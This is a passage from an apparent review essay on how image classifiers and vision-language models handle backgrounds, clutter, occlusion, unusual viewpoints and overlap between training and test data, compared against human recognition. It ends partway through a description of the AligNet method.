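Across all the networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly reduced it, so Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why the ImageNet networks depended less on the background.

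Pasting the object onto a background of its own class lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by almost 14 points, more than twice the further drop from making the background misleading. If random backgrounds had been compared only with the original photographs, the whole 20-point loss would have been attributed to the setting. The same problem affects the estimate that about 35% of images need their background to be classified correctly. That figure includes every image that the network gets right in the original and wrong after the swap, and some of these failures probably come from the pasting.

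Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. A randomly chosen background is much less likely to have that effect.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did better when they had only the background, but they also tended to have smaller gaps. They were better at using both the object and the background, and recognising the object better made a misleading background less harmful, as in the cow example. Training on images with random backgrounds worked best, raising accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowering it somewhat on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

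### Backgrounds that fit less and less well

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between matching and random backgrounds with a continuous scale. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery and checked the results by eye. This gave them 1,137 empty backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects, or about 14 million possible pairs.

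The scale comes from the last layers of ten classifiers. Each label i has its own list of weights u_i in that layer, and labels that depend on similar features have lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two labels is

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

averaged over the ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. An object's distance from a background is its label's distance from the label of whatever stood there originally. Putting a hen where another bird used to be is a small change, and putting a television there is a large one.

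All 35 models in the study became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and furthest pairs. They included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, so learning from text doesn't remove the effect. Models can also use the background alone to predict an object's class. Given a scene with the object removed, six representative models named its class correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

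The decline is an average over many scenes. Against some backgrounds, more often built or furnished ones, accuracy rose with distance. The result also depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, or CLIP's text encoder, the curves looked quite different. They found the same decline with scales based on other image networks, which makes it less likely that the classifiers' own last layers created the pattern. Nobody in the study looked at the composites to name the objects, so it is unknown whether people would find the distant pairs harder.

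### How other objects compete with the target

A background can mislead a classifier even when it contains no other object. In a crowded sink, the classifier also has labels for the plates, and it adds their features to the same total as the mug's.

ResNet-50, for example, reduces a 224-pixel photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with its own list of features f_i. It averages the 49 lists into one, a step called pooling, and then computes a weighted sum for each label. This is the same as averaging the evidence for the label over all the positions:

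z_k = (1/49) Σ_i (w_k · f_i) + b_k

where w_k holds the weights for label k and b_k is a constant. Suppose a mug covers five positions, with 20 units of evidence for "mug" at each, and plates cover 15, with 10 units each for "plate". Ignoring the constants, the score for "mug" is 5 × 20 / 49 = 2.0 and the score for "plate" is 15 × 10 / 49 = 3.1. The classifier answers "plate", although its evidence for the mug is twice as strong wherever the mug appears. If a crop made the mug fill 30 positions, its score would be 12.2.

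Many vision transformers collect evidence in an extra list of numbers, the class token, instead of taking a plain average. Attention can give some patches more influence than others, so a transformer could in principle ignore the plates. Bersch and colleagues tested how well this works in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, by applying the last layer to each patch separately. In some of the model's errors, many patches supported the correct object. The correct label was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases, usually second.

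They then wrote a rule that swaps the top answer for the runner-up when the two scores are close, the patches supporting the runner-up form a tighter cluster, and the two labels aren't near neighbours on the distance scale. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. With some other corrections, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on 75,000 images, though the researchers had chosen the rule's settings on the same images. Combining the evidence better would solve only part of the problem, because most of the decline with distance came from images in which few patches supported the object.

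Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, by cutting objects out of some photographs and pasting them into others. In a living room, a detector often missed a pasted elephant, and at one position labelled it a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it didn't touch. As the researchers moved it around the room, the detector stopped finding a cup and some books, and changed another object's label from chair to couch.

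In a test on 29 photographs, pasting in an object disturbed the detection of other objects at 20.6% of positions, by a fairly loose standard. The figure was 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the others, so most of the disturbance involved overlap.

In one of their examples, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label, but also blacking out everything inside the box except the cat changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The detector was therefore combining the cat's features with those of its surroundings, both inside and outside the box. This is a single example, and detectors also have steps that classifiers lack, such as discarding overlapping boxes, which can spread an error across the picture.

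### More than one correct answer

Clutter can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that 33.3% have more than one valid label. One photograph with the official label "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt and other objects on ImageNet's list. The official label often reflects the search term used to find the picture, and that term may not name the most noticeable object.

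If a picture shows two equally prominent objects and the official label is one of them at random, a classifier that recognises both will be right only half the time. If a third of images were like this, no classifier could score above 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%. EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 91.3% against the official labels. So in many images with several objects, either one object is more prominent or the model has learned which object ImageNet tends to label.

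If any valid label counts as correct, most models do about as well on images with several labels as on images with one. This doesn't show that clutter is harmless, because a classifier shown a picture with five valid labels can give any of the five and be marked correct.

### Hidden objects and crowded ones

Crowding and occlusion often occur together in a sink, but only occlusion removes information from the picture. When plates surround a mug without covering any of it, every visible detail of the mug remains, but the mug is harder to find and its features are harder to keep apart from those of the plates. A plate in front of the mug hides details, such as the handle that distinguishes it from a bowl. Occlusion can therefore make a photograph an unfair test, whereas crowding alone seldom does if people have time to look around.

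Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, measured the effects of unusual context and occlusion separately. The dataset covers ten categories, such as car, chair, sofa and train. To find unusual contexts, they searched the web for odd pairings such as "car" and "hotdog", and removed pictures that differed from the training images in more than one way. For occlusion, they pasted animals, plants and people over 40 to 60% of the object and part of its surroundings. They cropped every image to the object's box before giving it to the classifier, which had been trained on ImageNet and then on ordinary pictures of the ten categories.

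| Test images | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3, a smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 83.9% | 79.5% |
| New pose | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| New context | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 53.2% |

ResNet-50 lost almost 19 points in a new context, even though cropping had removed most of the scene, and 25 points under occlusion. It is risky to conclude that context matters more than pose in general, because the two changes may not have been equally large. For example, photographing a car from slightly above the usual angle is a mild change of pose, while a car with a hot dog on top is a strange sight.

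ResNet-50 scored 43.5% on images with both a new pose and a new context, lower than with either change alone. Multiplying the separate effects, as Abbas and Deny did for rotation and size, would predict about 59%, so this method may overestimate accuracy on images such as an upturned mug in a flower bed.

Training on artificially altered images helped little. The best of three methods raised accuracy by 1.8 points on new contexts and 1.3 points under occlusion. Zhao and colleagues also found no clear difference in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers. They say the images wouldn't fool a person, but they report no human scores. The claim seems likely for a car beside a hot dog but is less certain for a chair that is 60% hidden.

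### Cropping ObjectNet to the object

The low scores networks got on ObjectNet in 2019 could mean that they failed to recognise objects in odd poses, or failed to pick out the right object in a messy room. Ali Borji tried to separate these explanations by drawing a box around each target and giving six networks only the contents of the box.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, reports that cropping the photographs raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the figures published by Barbu and colleagues, because the networks scored lower on full photographs in Borji's tests than in the published ones. Borji hadn't been able to run the original code. The smaller gain is the safer estimate of how much cropping reduces the published drop of 40 to 45 points. It leaves about 25 to 35 points unexplained, and Borji agrees that the networks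 still did badly.

The effect varied between objects. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the analysis, cropping raised accuracy on bananas from 26.9% to 70.3%. A banana looks much the same from most sides, so the main problem was probably finding it in the image.

Cropping removes competing objects and misleading scenery, shows the classifier which object to name, and makes that object larger. Size alone can matter a great deal. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues pasted objects of different sizes onto plain natural backgrounds. ResNet-50's accuracy on objects filling a tenth of the picture was about 40% of its accuracy on objects filling the frame. Training on more images reduced the difference. They also found that testing at a higher resolution raised most models' ObjectNet scores. Borji's gain from cropping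 therefore can't be due to removing clutter alone.

Djolonga and colleagues partly accept the criticism. They suggest that ObjectNet's clutter can make the correct label hard to define, so that the test goes beyond covariate shift. A newer estimate by Volkov and colleagues partly supports this concern. When GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 give the same answer for an ObjectNet image, that answer differs from the official label 9.0% of the time, compared with 5.3% for ImageNet images of the same classes. From this difference, they estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet images have wrong labels. This assumes that the models share mistakes equally often on both datasets, which is doubtful because unusual poses may mislead both models in the same way.

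The main reply to Borji is that people manage with the full photograph. In the Plymouth study, cropping to the object improved people's accuracy by only 2 points when they could look for as long as they liked. If people can find the mug and name it, a classifier held to the human standard should do both. The reply is weaker when a photograph shows several objects with no instruction about which to name, because people would then disagree with the official label too. Cropped and full images test different abilities, so comparing a classifier's scores on the two helps to show whether it has trouble with the object or with the scene.

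Cropping can also make recognition harder. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet photographs to the largest labelled object, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The surroundings in ImageNet photographs usually fit the object and help to identify it, whereas ObjectNet photographs show objects in randomly chosen rooms.

The models also differed in how much their accuracy depended on the rest of the picture. On full images, EVA-02 scored 91.4% and Gemma 4, an open vision-language model from 2026, scored 75.4%. On tight crops of all 96,051 labelled objects, which were often small, Gemma 4 scored 59.7% and EVA-02 58.0%. EVA-02's 16-point lead on full images evidently depends on the framing and surroundings it learned from ImageNet.

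### People use context too

People also use the background to recognise objects. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object in each ImageNet picture. The researchers gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the annotators could recognise them only by zooming in and considering what was nearby. A few pale pixels, for example, are recognisable as a sock only because they are at the end of a leg.

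Context can also mislead people. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) cites a 2004 experiment by Davenport and Potter in which people saw photographs for 80 ms and named the main object more accurately when it belonged in its setting. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time. This fits the Plymouth result that the full scene lowered people's accuracy much more after a brief glimpse than without a time limit.

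A classifier can therefore use the background and still meet the human standard. Using the scene is sensible when an object is blurred, tiny or half hidden, and Xiao and colleagues make the same point about human vision. A classifier falls short when an odd setting changes its answer about an object that people can still name. To measure this, researchers need human accuracy on the same objects with and without their surroundings. Otherwise they can't tell whether a 10-point loss in accuracy is a flaw in the classifier or a loss that people would share.

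### Vision-language models and impossible scenes

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) introduce a test that does include people. Its image set, ContraSense, has 4,698 generated images that defy common sense. Some show objects in unlikely places, such as a wooden boat in a modern bathroom, and others show black bananas, giant cats or burning ice. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, an image generator drew the pictures, and five people removed or corrected faulty items.

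Each image comes with six multiple-choice questions about the objects' category, colour and number, how they relate to each other, whether they defy common sense, and what is oddest about the picture. The image's score is the lowest of its six question scores, so one mistake makes the image count as a failure.

| Model | Ordinary images | Objects in unlikely places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 62.3% |
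| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4% | 53.4% |

People scored 96.0% on the full set of strange images. The gap between people and models is large, but the scoring makes it look larger than it would if the task were naming objects. If a model were equally likely to answer each of the six questions correctly, and its mistakes were independent, a score of 62.3% would mean it answered about 92% of individual questions correctly, and a score of 86.1% would mean about 97.5%.

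The two sets of questions also differ. The ordinary images have no oddity to identify, so Lin and colleagues replaced that question with one about common sense. Models answered the new question correctly more than 95% of the time even when random noise replaced the picture. Part of the drop between the columns may therefore come from the harder sixth question for the strange images. Objects in unlikely places were among the easier kinds of strange image for most models, while GPT-4.1 fell to 45.5% on objects in impossible states, such as burning ice.

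The newest model in the study is GPT-4.1, from 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Of the six questions, the one about the object's category is closest to classification, but Lin and colleagues don't give separate human scores for it.

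## Whether test images are still new to models trained on web data

A fair test image has to be recognisable to people and new to the classifier. It was easy to argue that test images were new when classifiers learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, but SigLIP 2 learned from 10 billion web images. Even if only one in a hundred million of those shows a mug from below in a crowded sink, the model has trained on 100 such pictures. If it names the mug correctly in a test image, that may be because it trained on similar pictures rather than because it can generalise to new kinds.

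### Copies, near neighbours and familiar conditions

Training data can overlap with a test to different degrees. The data may contain a copy of the test photograph, which the model could in effect have memorised, or a close match, such as a similar mug in a similar sink. Or the data may contain only the same conditions, such as pans in sinks and mugs held up to the camera, so the model must combine what it learned from separate pictures.

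In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for copies and near neighbours of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with text. They measured how similar two images are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. The table compares LAION-400M with ImageNet's training images for three test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches of ImageNet's classes.

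| Test set | Test images | With a near copy in ImageNet's training images | With a near copy in LAION-400M | Closest match is in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 | 16.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 97.9% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 63.2% |

Neither collection contains near copies of ObjectNet's photographs, which people took specially for the test. Later web collections may contain some, because the images have been online since 2019. Copies seem to be a bigger problem for sketches, but they affect only 3% of that test.

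Near neighbours are far more common, and models tend to be more accurate on images that have them. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly named about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a copy. This doesn't prove that the neighbours helped, because a typical sketch of a dog probably has more neighbours than an odd one and is also easier to recognise.

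### Removing the nearest training images

To test for cause and effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the web images most similar to the test images and trained CLIP again from scratch. They started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, after removing repeats, and added ImageNet's training images to it. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar. The remaining web images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training images are, but there were still well over a hundred times as many of them.

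| Images removed before training | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| 8.3 million closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| 0.27 million closest to ObjectNet | 50.1% | 43.7% |
| 12.4 million closest to any of six test sets | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Removing the training images closest to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 percentage points. Models trained only on ImageNet that do equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its advantage over them, which fell from about 36 points to 31.

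Removing images close to ObjectNet lowered the ObjectNet score by 0.3 points, which is too small to mean anything. When the researchers instead removed images close to one of the other test sets, the ObjectNet score moved by up to 1.3 points, with no obvious pattern. They also repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's photographs. Removing images close to ObjectNet then lowered the score by 2.0 points, but removing images close to any other single test set lowered it by between 1.4 and 2.0 points.

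The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence about viewpoint than it seems. The procedure deleted only about one web image in 750, so a picture of a different mug from below could easily have remained. The similarity measure may also miss changes in viewpoint. If CLIP's encoder gives a mug nearly the same vector from every side, an upright mug in ImageNet already counts as a close match for a mug seen from below, and few web images will be closer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their measure agreed well with one based on a larger encoder, though least well on ObjectNet (a correlation of 0.80). But both encoders were versions of CLIP, so they could miss the same changes.

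### Removing a whole style

After the deletions, LAION still contained millions of drawings that resembled no particular test sketch. A second study involving all five researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), therefore removed drawings altogether. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training set contains near copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images of the same kind.

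They sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into photographs, "renditions" (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) and ambiguous cases. They judged mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, realistic texture as photographs and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels, set the acceptance thresholds for 98% precision, and were left with 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles. Then they trained the same CLIP model on different sets of 57 million images.

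| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained no renditions. The ratio between the first and last rows stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger sets too.

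The measurements in the 2023 and 2024 papers are compatible, although the 2024 paper says that it directly challenges the earlier conclusion. At least 6.4% of the training set in the 2023 experiment still consisted of renditions, from which CLIP could learn how a drawing relates to a real object without needing a drawing much like the one in the test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science*, a summary of the group's own work, reconciles the two results in the same way, saying that these models need training data of the right kind but don't rely only on similar examples. The 2024 result rules out the stronger reading of the 2023 result, that large amounts of varied data teach a model to cope with any new kind of image.

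Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other kinds of shift, but their study did not test this for unusual viewpoints, such as a mug seen from below. It counts ObjectNet among the photographs, and the training set without drawings still contained whatever unusual angles and untidy rooms people had photographed. A comparable experiment on viewpoint would have to find and remove every picture of an object from below. Drawings are fairly easy to recognise as a group, but what counts as an unusual viewpoint differs between a mug, a chair and a banana. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment at web scale.

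### Unusual angles and pairings in web data

*Puffin-World* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how common unusual camera angles are. Liao and colleagues built a model that estimates camera tilt from a single picture and ran it on 28 public image collections. In CC12M, a set of captioned web images, the camera points down by 2.8 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8 degrees. Sideways tilt has a standard deviation of 5.7 degrees. Both standard deviations are larger in ImageNet, at 15.7 and 7.8 degrees, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily contain a larger share of odd angles. The paper concludes that common datasets have far too few strongly tilted views.

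Even a rare camera angle can appear in many pictures if the collection is huge. If CC12M's angles followed a bell curve, the camera would point down by more than 45 degrees in about one picture in 5,700. In 10 billion images of the same kind, that would be about 1.7 million, more than ImageNet's training set. If one picture in 10,000 shows a mug, about 170 of them would show a mug from steeply above. The true number is probably higher, because the distribution leans towards downward views. These figures cover only the camera's angle, so a picture of a mug lying on its side, taken with a level camera, would count as ordinary.

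This shows that the novelty condition is ambiguous, because it accepts images that are merely rare in the training data, and "rare" could mean a small share or a small number. One picture in 5,700 is a small share, but a model may learn more from 1.7 million examples than from the far fewer that ImageNet would contain at the same rate. Networks can also carry over some of what they learn about a viewpoint from one category to another, as the experiments with rendered objects showed, so the model may need fewer than 170 mugs.

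For clutter, researchers have linked accuracy directly to the contents of the training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words occur together in LAION-400M's captions. Common words form common pairs, so they corrected for this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

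Suppose "mug" appears in one caption in 1,000 and "tulip" in one in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one caption in 2 million. If they appear together in only one in 20 million, the PMI is ln 0.1, or −2.3.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from ImageNet's classes beside something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information, a measure of how often two things occur together relative to chance, than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models, at 14.8 points in the smallest and 13.4 in the largest. Because an image generator may draw unfamiliar pairs less convincingly, they also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The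 added picture took up at most a tenth of the image, and the gap was still 10 points.

Nobody tested people on these images, but a small pasted tulip is very unlikely to stop them from recognising a mug. Captions are also an imperfect record of what a picture shows, since people rarely mention background objects such as a sink. Even so, the results suggest that clutter still affects models trained on web-scale data. CLIP was trained on a great many images of mugs, but how well it identifies one still depends on whether the object beside it often appears with mugs.

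Training on pasted images reduced the gap to 1 point on other pasted images but made little difference on the generated ones. Qu and Xie point out that covering every combination of objects with training data would be infeasible, but models don't need all of them. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations that never occur in its training images, and found that its success depends on how often the individual objects appear there. If developers publish their training data, checking which combinations are absent from it is also a practical way to find photographs that are still new.

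### Distortions made to be new

Another approach is to make images that hardly anyone would have put on the web. Li and colleagues made LAION-C by applying six artificial distortions to ImageNet validation photographs in 16 everyday classes, such as bottle, chair and dog. To support their claim that the images were new to models trained on web data, they made three comparisons with ImageNet-C, an older set of distorted images. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on the LAION-C distortions.

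- They searched LAION for the distortions in ImageNet-C, which include blur, noise and fog, and easily found similar pictures.
- They tested the same models on both sets, using the same 16 classes. Scores were high and close together on ImageNet-C but lower and more varied on LAION-C.
- They compared the features of each set with those of LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which is zero when two collections have the same average features and the same spread. It was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

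The search shows that ImageNet-C is no longer new, but not that LAION-C is new. The second check is ambiguous because an image can also be difficult for other reasons, such as most of the object being covered. The feature distance is the most direct of the three checks, but it compares whole collections. LAION could be far from LAION-C on average and still contain thousands of glitched pictures, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a program that anyone can download. Together, the checks are good evidence that LAION-C's distortions are rarer on the web than blur or fog, but they don't establish that the models had never trained on anything similar.

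LAION-C meets the recognition condition less well. Averaged over all distortions and strengths, the typical participant named 47.0% of the images correctly and the best one 55.2%. EVA-G, a vision transformer, scored 67.5%, GPT-4o 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Most people therefore would not recognise many of the images. Each image was shown to only one person, so we can't tell which ones most people would recognise.

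The models may also have succeeded without relying much on the object. In one distortion, small patches of other photographs hide about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. People averaged 29.1% accuracy on these images, and EVA-G averaged 53.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that some models used the strips of background left between the patches, which would fit the low error consistency between people and models. They also trained one model on the distortions, and its accuracy on the patched images rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the images still contain usable information, though people can't necessarily use it.

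LAION-C doesn't test new viewpoints or settings, because its images are ordinary ImageNet photographs with distortions added. The patches are the distortion most like clutter, though real clutter seldom covers an object in hundreds of small squares. The results count against the idea that web-trained models can only handle what they have trained on, since the best of them coped with pictures that are at least very uncommon. But Taori's team found that robustness to artificial changes is at best a weak guide to robustness in natural photographs, so a model that does well on LAION-C might still mistake an upturned mug for a bowl.

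### Hidden words and animals

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, late 2026) gives the opposite result. It contains 2,813 images whose subject appears only when the viewer combines many small parts into a whole. Examples include park bench ornaments that spell "Faith", an animal made of typed characters, a mirrored sentence and a Chinese idiom fused into a single character. Across the 12 kinds of task, 11 vision-language models averaged 18.7%, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, reached 29.7%. The same models averaged 78.4% on ordinary photographs of animals.

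Seven people each answered 60 questions from a sample of 120 and averaged 66.4%. Pu and colleagues then gave three models one of the two question forms, with the same wording and marking rules. The two people who took that form averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%.

Not all of these images meet the non-expert standard either. Of the 120 items, 107 were solved by at least one person and 80 by a majority, so a third of the sample fails the standard as usually read, which is that most people can solve the item. The majority count is rough because one form had five viewers and the other had two. If 70% of all people could solve an item, the chance that a majority would solve it is 84% with five viewers but 49% with two, since both must be right. Some items also require special knowledge, such as reading Chinese or recognising a public figure from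 an abstract portrait.

Even without the doubtful items, the models would still fail on images that people can recognise. On the shared form, the two people gave 80 right answers out of 120, so both must have been right on at least 20 of the 60 items. GPT-5.5 was right on 11 items, so it failed on at least nine that both people solved, and probably on many more.

Three of the tasks involve naming an animal, and these are the closest to image classification. The table gives scores from the main test, in which the models answered every item and people answered a sample.

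| How the animal appears | People | Best model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As black and white patches | 71.4% | 88.2% | 72.9% |
| As a pattern of typed characters | 68.6% | 47.4% | 0.9% |
| Hidden in the layout of a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

Models do well when the object's outline survives and badly when they have to ignore a convincing picture of something else. In LAION-C, by contrast, any part of the photograph that is still visible can help. The two tests favour different abilities, which probably explains much of why models do better than people on LAION-C and far worse on the other test.

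Pu and colleagues didn't measure how much their images differ from any training set. They took the colour-dot pictures, the portraits and the fused characters from the web, and pictures made of typed characters have circulated online for decades. The models may therefore have failed on some kinds of image they had trained on, which would mean that including such images in the training data isn't enough. GPT-5.1 recognised 44.6% of the typed animals, far more than the newer GPT-5.5. We can't infer much from these results about a mug in a sink, whose parts are visible and whose scene doesn't disguise it as something else.

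### A lifetime of looking at objects

People, too, may have already seen views like those in the test images. Anyone who washes up has often seen mugs from below, so recognising one from that angle in a sink may require no more generalisation from a person than from a model trained on web data.

The amounts and kinds of experience differ, however. *Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* estimates that a child's eyes come to rest on something about 90 million times by the age of two. This assumes a rate of 1.4 times a second with no time for sleep, so half the total is more realistic. Either figure is far below the billions of images used to train recent encoders. The child's views are also much less varied, since many children spend their first year mostly in one or two buildings. They may know only one toaster, but they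 see it from many angles and in different light. A web collection has the opposite bias, with millions of different toasters, each photographed once or twice from a flattering angle.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested whether people owe their robustness to long exposure. If they do, young children should cope badly with distorted pictures and improve with age. The researchers showed photographs to 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, and asked them to point to one of 16 icons. Each photograph appeared for 300 milliseconds. Some had random black and white pixels, and others had warped details. Children aged four to six were already very robust and did better than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that matched human robustness had needed far more images.

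This is good evidence that people don't need practice with a distortion to recognise objects despite it, because children rarely see random black and white pixels in daily life. It is less helpful for viewpoint and clutter, which Huber and colleagues didn't test and which children encounter constantly. Recognition seems to develop more slowly under those conditions. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites earlier studies in which recognition of familiar objects in clutter, noise or unusual orientations didn't reach adult level until at least the age of ten. The two accounts disagree somewhat about noise, perhaps because children can be robust to it at five and still improve until ten. The slow improvement may come from experience, but long-range connections in the brain also develop throughout those years.

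The non-expert standard is fair even when people already know the objects in the test images, because their answers are evidence that a picture contains enough information, however they learned to recognise what it shows. But this familiarity undermines the claim that people generalise while models merely remember. Researchers would have to use objects that nobody has handled to measure how well people generalise to new ones. The shape-matching test by Bonnen's team includes such invented shapes, but its overall human score also covers chairs and cars, and participants don't have to name anything.

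## Whether more human-like models are more robust

Human recognition can be a useful yardstick even if machines see completely differently. Researchers who try to make models more human-like often make the stronger assumption that a model which sees as people do will cope better when the images change. A model that always gave the same answer as most people would pass any fair test, because such a test contains only images that most people can name. But real models are only partly like people. They may resemble people in the errors they make, the parts of an image they use or the objects they treat as similar, and becoming more human-like in one of these ways might not help a model to recognise a mug from below.

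### Likeness and accuracy in existing models

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared which parts of a picture mattered to people and to 84 networks. The human data came mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the parts of a picture they think are important for recognising the object. For each network, the researchers mapped how strongly each pixel affected the output. They then correlated these maps with the human ones and divided the result by the correlation between groups of people, so a score of 100% would mean a network was as close to people as people are to one another.

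The most human-like network, DenseNet-121, had a likeness score of 38%. More accurate networks tended to be less like people. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 85.8%, but its likeness score was 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks scored no better than a single generic map made by averaging everyone's marks. People mostly marked animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks made more use of the surroundings.

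Fel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have become better than people at the task, or that they may use shortcuts, which are patterns that predict ImageNet's labels without being part of the object. Shortcuts would probably fail in a new setting, but a real advantage might not. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it used ordinary ImageNet pictures. It also shows only a correlation, since the networks differed in size, design and training data.

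Later studies also found that a model can be robust without being human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared vision transformers with people's judgements of how bad distorted pictures looked. Larger models were less like people, as were models trained with more image alterations or stronger measures against overfitting, both of which developers use to improve generalisation. The researchers varied these settings themselves, so this is better evidence of cause than the survey, but judging distortions is a different task from naming objects. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 17 networks trained to resist images altered to fool them. Networks with higher robustness scores were no closer to people, perhaps because this training guards only against small changes to natural images. Li and colleagues found that the best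 models outperformed people on the LAION-C distortions but made largely different errors.

The decline in likeness is avoidable. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with a penalty for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. A vision transformer's likeness score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Two of the other networks only matched their published accuracy when trained the same way without the penalty, which suggests that the human data caused the improvement. But the main results cover only ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether these networks also became more robust.

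### AligNet

The AligNet project tested its models on shifted images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which Google DeepMind and several German institutes developed and published in *Nature* in November 2025. The method uses the odd-one-out task, in which the viewer picks which of three pictures fits least well with the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour.

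Psychologists had already collected 4.7 million human judgements of this kind in a dataset called THINGS, but these covered only 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models directly on the judgements, the models overfitted and usually became worse at learning new classes. The team therefore used the judgements to train a "teacher" model, which produced training data for other models.

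The teacher was a SigLIP image encoder, which the team left unchanged apart from an added transformation of its output. If x is the encoder's vector for a picture, the transformation and the similarity between two pictures i and j are

x′ = Wx + b, s_ij = x′_i · x′_j

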